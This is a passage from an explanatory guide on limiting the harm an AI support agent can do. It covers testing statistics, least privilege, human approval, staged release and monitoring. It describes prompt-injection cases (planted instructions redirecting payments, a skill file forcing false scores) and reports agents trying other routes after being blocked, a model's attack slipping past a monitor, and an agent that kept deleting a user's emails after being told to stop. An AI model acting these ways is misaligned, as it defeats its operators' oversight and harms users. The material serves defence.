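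Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the business. With 50,000 conversations a month, the company could lose £2,500 a month to wrongful refunds, so the tests could pay for themselves quickly. A shop with 500 conversations a month would lose £25 at the same rate and could reasonably skip most refund tests. The same reasoning doesn't apply to leaks, because a single stolen customer database could cost the shop more than all its refunds.

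Small deployers also have less data and expertise for testing. A new shop has no archive of refund requests, and its owner may never have read a tool specification. The vendor of the support software can test more easily, because it serves many shops with similar settings and can spread the cost of a covering array and professional attackers across them. A shop can ask the vendor which configurations it tested, how many runs it made and how many it excluded. But the shop may have too little bargaining power to get an answer, and the vendor's tests won't cover the shop's particular refund rules.

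Developers can't do all of this testing for deployers, because they don't know each business's rules. Anthropic can't know, for example, that a particular shop refunds broken kettles without a photograph but requires one for broken lamps. Still, it is wasteful for thousands of customers to repeat similar tests, which is a fair argument for developers to publish results by context and state the assumptions behind them. That would save every deployer much of the effort of reading system cards.

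A deployer with little time can reduce what needs testing. Five integrations that are each off or read-only have 32 combinations instead of 531,441, and none of them can issue a refund. The owner could start with those, read a few dozen conversations a week, and leave the payment service on read-only until the records contain enough refund requests to test with.

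## How can a deployer limit the harm that testing cannot rule out?

Tests can put an upper bound on how often the support assistant is likely to fail. A deployer can also restrict the assistant's permissions, which limits the harm each failure can do even if nobody knows the failure rate.

Suppose that 20,000 of the company's 50,000 monthly conversations are refund requests, and that the assistant handled 1,000 realistic refund requests in testing without a failure. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is then about 0.3%, or 60 failures a month. If the code behind the refund tool rejects anything above £50, those failures can cost at most

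60 × £50 = £3,000 a month.

With a limit of £5,000 per refund, the same test record cannot rule out losses of £300,000 a month. To bring that figure back to £3,000 by testing alone, the company would have to show that the failure rate is below 0.003%, which takes about 100,000 runs without a failure. It is much easier to lower the refund limit, which means changing one number in the payment code.

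### What the calculation assumes

The £3,000 figure is based on one refund per failed task. An assistant that retries after a timeout might pay the same customer five times, so the code should also refuse a second refund on the same order. The figure of 60 failures a month is also only an average, and there could be 70 or more in an unlucky month.

The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the tests. If they don't, the 0.3% doesn't apply, and in the worst case all 20,000 requests could end in a wrongful £50 refund, for a loss of £1 million. A limit on total daily refunds caps each day's loss whatever the failure rate. If the assistant normally pays out £3,500 a day, the company could set the limit at £5,000 and refer any further requests to staff. Even if the assistant failed every time, the company would lose at most £5,000 a day until somebody stopped it. However, some customers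 with genuine claims will wait longer on busy days.

The harm from leaks is harder to cap because a stolen record has no fixed price, but the company can limit how many records the system can access in each conversation. If the lookup tool returns only the current customer's orders, 60 failures expose at most 60 customers, whereas a tool that accepts any search could expose the whole database in one failure.

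### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the permissions that its current task needs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the deployer should revoke or narrow those permissions when the task ends. In practice, many companies give an agent every permission its role might need.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared limiting agents' permissions by department with also limiting them by task, using invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of all permissions, weighted by risk. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised this to 84.4%. But 21% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they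 needed, more than twice the maximum Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the system removed by mistake.

The company can also use short-lived credentials, which are keys to its systems that expire when the conversation ends. An attacker who steals one can't use it later, but these credentials don't prevent a wrongful refund during the conversation. Noyan mentions that companies already issue time-limited credentials, but doesn't measure how much they help with agents.

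A list of permitted tools is often too coarse. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update the monthly rent payment. An attacker has planted instructions in the notice to redirect a different payment to the attacker's account. Both actions use the same tool, so a rule that permits the tool by name also permits the theft.

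Sharma and colleagues measured how much unnecessary privilege several defences allow. They presented each defence with thousands of possible tool calls, most of which the task didn't need, and recorded which it would allow. An unneeded irreversible action that affects money or other people counted 27 times as much as an unneeded harmless read. They also ran 97 ordinary tasks with and without each defence. The table gives the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions.

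| Defence | How it decides | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | Permits the tools the task needs, with any details | 35.5% | Not measured |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A model judges each call | 30.1% | 3.4 points |
| AC4A | A model writes a policy once per task | 11.1% | 35.1 points |
| Progent | A model writes a policy and updates it as results arrive | 10.3% | None |
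| CaMeL | Software tracks where each value came from | 9.0% | 21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | A model compares each call with the user's request | 8.1% | 11.3 points |

The last four defences are too close to rank by the calls they allow, because their 95% intervals overlap, but all four are clearly more restrictive than a list of tool names. AC4A appears to be Sharma's own system, but it lost the most tasks, so the comparison shows no sign of favouring it. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels for whether a task needed a call, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules.

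*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a similar idea against attacks. A model writes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, and ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan. On recorded runs of a 2024 agent, this reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the checks also flagged something in 40% of harmless tasks.

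A looser version of the defence ignores lookups of the user's own data and doesn't enforce the order of steps. Shavit reports that it blocks 8.8% of harmless tasks and that attacks succeed in 4.3% of runs. However, the 4.3% figure counts warnings as blocks, and 27.6% of harmless tasks triggered a warning or a block. Having a second model review the flagged calls reduced this to 21.1% without approving any harmful call. All these results come from replaying fixed attacks, with no attacker adapting to the defence. When Shavit tried a current agent, the attacks failed even without the defence.

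### Separating outside text, private data and outgoing channels

The support assistant's 24 theft paths exist because a single agent can read outside text, look up private data and send messages.

The company could divide the work between two agents. The first reads emails, delivery notes and supplier pages, but has no access to private data and can't send anything. It fills in a short form with an order number and a reason chosen from a list. The second uses the form to look up the order and reply to the customer, but never reads the original message. Neither agent then has all the access an attacker would need to steal data. The code must still check that the order belongs to the sender, since an outsider can put somebody else's order number in an email. It must also keep customers' delivery notes out of the order records that the second agent reads.

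The main drawback is lost detail. A customer may explain that her kettle, which was a present, has a cracked lid and that she would prefer a new lid to a refund. If the form contains only the word "damaged", the second agent will probably offer her a refund.

CaMeL makes a similar separation in software. A model plans the task from the user's request alone, and the software tracks which values came from outside and restricts what the agent can do with them. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL would have permitted every step the attacker needed in 16 of 609 attacks, compared with 99 for the list of tool names. But completion of ordinary tasks fell from 86.6% to 64.9%.

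Some of that loss may be avoidable if the software helps an agent continue after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) describes a defence that also tracks where information came from, but suggests permitted alternatives when it blocks an action. Its developers observed no successful attacks in their own tests, which included 20 simulated corporate tasks. The agent's success rate on those tasks was only 35.0% without one recovery feature and 56.5% without another.

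### Enforcement outside the model

A £50 limit in the payment code holds whatever the model writes, whereas one in the system prompt depends on the model following it. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), planted instructions led four models to misuse their permissions in 90.55% of cases on average with one agent design and 79.05% with another. Blocking software also reduced leaks in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, and a hardened platform greatly reduced attacks on GPT-5.4 in Niu and colleagues' tests.

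In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a general version of such a check for the personal assistant OpenClaw. Before the agent uses any tool, a model proposes which files, websites and commands the task needs, and the user confirms the list. Code then checks each tool call and asks the user about anything unclear. Some fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords, apply to every task.

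The system's developers tested it on five models, using existing attacks that nobody had adapted to it. On average, the share of attacks that failed rose from 57% to 87% when the attack was in a skill file, and from 62% to 90% on one test of malicious tool descriptions. On skill files, the share rose from 65% to 94% for GPT-5.4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 already stopped 98% of attacks without the system. The agents kept 87.4% of their normal success on ordinary tasks when every request for approval was refused, and 95.1% when up to three approvals per task were allowed. The check used about 5% more tokens.

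The paper describes six skill-file attacks that still worked on GPT-5.4, and they show the limits of checking actions. In one, a skill file told the agent to skip its review of environmentally friendly websites and give them a high score. The agent made no suspicious tool call, so the software had nothing to block. An attacker could similarly plant a false policy that customers of a partner shop always get refunds. A £30 refund to the right customer on the right order would then pass all the support company's checks.

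External limits also need maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Human approval

A person can catch a wrongful refund that fits all the rules, but only if they read the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts.

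To see how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default.

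The 89% is also consistent with auto mode's poor result in Sharma and colleagues' comparison, because auto mode looks for dangerous actions, while their test also counts safe actions that the task didn't need. But even when they gave harmful actions even more weight, auto mode allowed 28% of the weighted total, so it is a poor substitute for narrow permissions.

People do better when they get a few clear questions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. The session was short, so fatigue probably doesn't explain most of the failures. For example, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, probably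 because it seemed helpful.

Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group without rules. People chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't clearly save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Yan worked alone and used a scripted simulation, so the result needs repeating with real agents.

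Both the number of approval prompts and their content matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" button reduces prompt fatigue by quietly widening what the agent can do.

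If the support company's staff caught 13.6% of wrongful refunds, about 52 of the 60 would still go through. If they caught 59.6%, 24 would. Staff approval therefore can't replace the £50 limit. Checking all 20,000 requests at one minute each would also take 333 hours a month.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they can do and whether anyone can undo them. Code then blocks the worst actions, allows the safest and sends the rest to a person for approval. The support company could send only refunds above £50 to a manager, with the order, the amount and the customer's message on one screen. It should also plant some wrongful requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did, to find out how many its own managers catch.

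Even a good approval layer depends on the model behind it. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, added rules and human approval to OpenClaw and ran 47 attacks on each of six models. Without these defenses, OpenClaw stopped between 17% and 83% of attacks, depending on the model. With them, it stopped between 19% and 92%, so the worst result barely improved.

### Staged release

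The company can learn more about the failure rate by letting the assistant handle a small number of real requests while staff check every one. If they find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate falls and the company can let the assistant handle more requests. The table starts from the 1,000 clean tests.

| Stage | Refund requests | Upper limit at the start | Expected failures, at most | Cost at £50 each | Clean runs by the end |
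|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.30% | 1.5 | £75 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.20% | 3 | £150 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 0.10% | 7 | £350 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 (a full month) | 0.03% | 6 | £300 | 30,000 |

Recalculating the limit after each stage doesn't weaken it. An assistant whose failure rate is above one of these limits has at most a 5% chance of completing enough runs without a failure for the company to claim that limit. If staff find one failure, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, or 0.16% after 3,000 runs.

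Checking also costs money. At two minutes per request and £25 an hour, the first two stages cost about £1,700 and reduce the largest expected loss in a full month from £3,000 to £1,000. The third costs about £5,800 and reduces it by another £700 a month. The company could reasonably stop full checks after the second stage if the limit is £50, but should probably continue well beyond the third if it is £5,000.

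A staged rollout also needs a clear definition of failure. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on real users before release, but measured whether people liked the answers and missed that the model was flattering them. Anthropic introduced auto mode as the default in stages, starting with individual and team plans while business customers could still choose. Its announcement doesn't give a failure rate that would have stopped the rollout.

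When a deployer grants a new permission, the count of clean runs starts again from zero for the actions it newly allows. Suppose that after 10,000 clean runs, the company raises the refund limit from £50 to £200, and a tenth of requests fall in the new range. None of those runs could have paid out more than £50, so they provide no evidence about how often the assistant will wrongly pay larger amounts. If the company then runs 300 clean tests in the new range, the upper limit on the failure rate there is 1%. With 2,000 such requests a month, that means up to 20 failures and a loss of up to £4,000.

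The old count still applies to the other 18,000 requests if the assistant handles them as before. About five of them could still fail each month, but each failure can now cost £200 instead of £50. The company should therefore retest a sample of ordinary requests and, if possible, keep the £50 limit for them.

### Monitoring, stopping and undoing

An assistant can still make mistakes while acting within its permissions. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do. Someone therefore has to keep checking what the assistant does after the staged release ends.

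If staff check 50 random refund requests a day and the failure rate suddenly rises to 1%, they have a 39% chance of finding a failure on the first day and 92% within five days. After five days, the assistant would have made about 33 wrongful refunds, costing up to £1,650. Random checks are too slow for a sudden fault that affects every request, but such a fault would soon reach the daily limit.

Automatic stop rules can act sooner. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks are a useful warning because agents often try another way after being blocked. Monitoring software should rely more on an agent's actions than on its explanations, because Anthropic's monitor missed most of Mythos 5's attack when it could read the model's reasoning.

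The stop control has to work even if the agent ignores instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The support company's stop control should therefore cancel the assistant's credentials for the payment service and the mailbox rather than send the assistant a message telling it to stop.

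Delays can make some actions reversible. If the payment code holds each refund for 24 hours, staff who find a mistake within that time can cancel the refund before any money is lost. Holding outgoing email for ten minutes gives them a short chance to stop a leak. Customers wait a little longer in both cases. None of the studies above measures how much harm such delays prevent, but a company can estimate it from how quickly its staff find mistakes.

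### Do tight permissions make an agent useless?

Companies connect an agent to their systems so that it can act without constant supervision. A reasonable objection to strict limits is that an agent that can read little and has to ask about everything might be no more useful than a chatbot.

Badly chosen limits can have this effect. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, AC4A's policies stopped an agent from completing more than a third of the ordinary tasks. Progent left about the same amount of unnecessary privilege open without reducing the number of tasks completed, so the tightness of the limits alone doesn't explain the loss. Progent updates its policy as the task proceeds, so it can permit the particular payment that the agent has just looked up.

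The objection is stronger for open-ended work. With no approvals available, agents under ClawGuard kept 95% of their success on coding tasks but only 79% on web tasks, where it is harder to predict which sites an agent will need. Sharma and colleagues wrote a policy from the correct solutions, but even that policy permitted every necessary call in only 71 of 92 tasks. Separating private data from outside text also prevents some useful tasks, such as comparing a supplier's email with the company's sales records.

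Limits that interrupt people too often can also reduce safety. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A slightly looser limit may protect people better than a strict one because they are less likely to switch it off.

The objection is fairly weak for a support assistant, because its job is narrow. If nine out of ten refunds are below the £50 limit, the assistant can still pay those without help, and a manager handles the rest. The company can raise the limit later if the delays cost more than the extra risk.

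### A statement for the support assistant

Before full release, the company should record what it still doesn't know and who has accepted the risk. The example below assumes 1,000 clean tests and 2,000 clean live requests, and that each refund went to a customer's own order.

| Question | Statement |
|---|---|
| What does this cover? | Claude Opus 5 in the vendor's support software, with the system prompt, tools and permissions saved on the date of approval. |
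| What did we test? | 3,000 refund requests in English, a third of them simulated. Staff checked all of them and found no wrongful refunds. Ten people each spent a day attacking the assistant, and none succeeded. |
| What did we not test? | Other languages, very long conversations, payment outages of more than an hour, and attackers who persist for weeks. |
| How often could it fail? | Up to 0.1% of refund requests, or 20 a month, if use resembles the tests and staff missed nothing. Up to 26% of attackers like our testers could succeed. We have no limit for the untested conditions. |
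| What is the most we could lose? | About £1,000 a month from failures at that rate. In a sudden fault, £10,000, because finance checks refunds once a day and a fault could use up two daily limits of £5,000 between checks. A leak could expose one customer's orders per conversation, and we can't put a reliable price on that. |
| Who accepts this? | The operations director accepts the financial risk and the data protection lead accepts the risk of leaks. Both approvals expire after three months. |
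| What would withdraw approval? | Any confirmed leak, any day on which refunds reach the £5,000 limit without a known cause, or four wrongful refunds in a month's random sample of 1,500. If the true rate were 0.1%, four or more would turn up in only about 7% of months. |
| What would require new tests? | A new model version, system prompt, tool, permission or safeguard. The assistant keeps its old permissions until the tests are complete, or staff take over if the old version is no longer available. |
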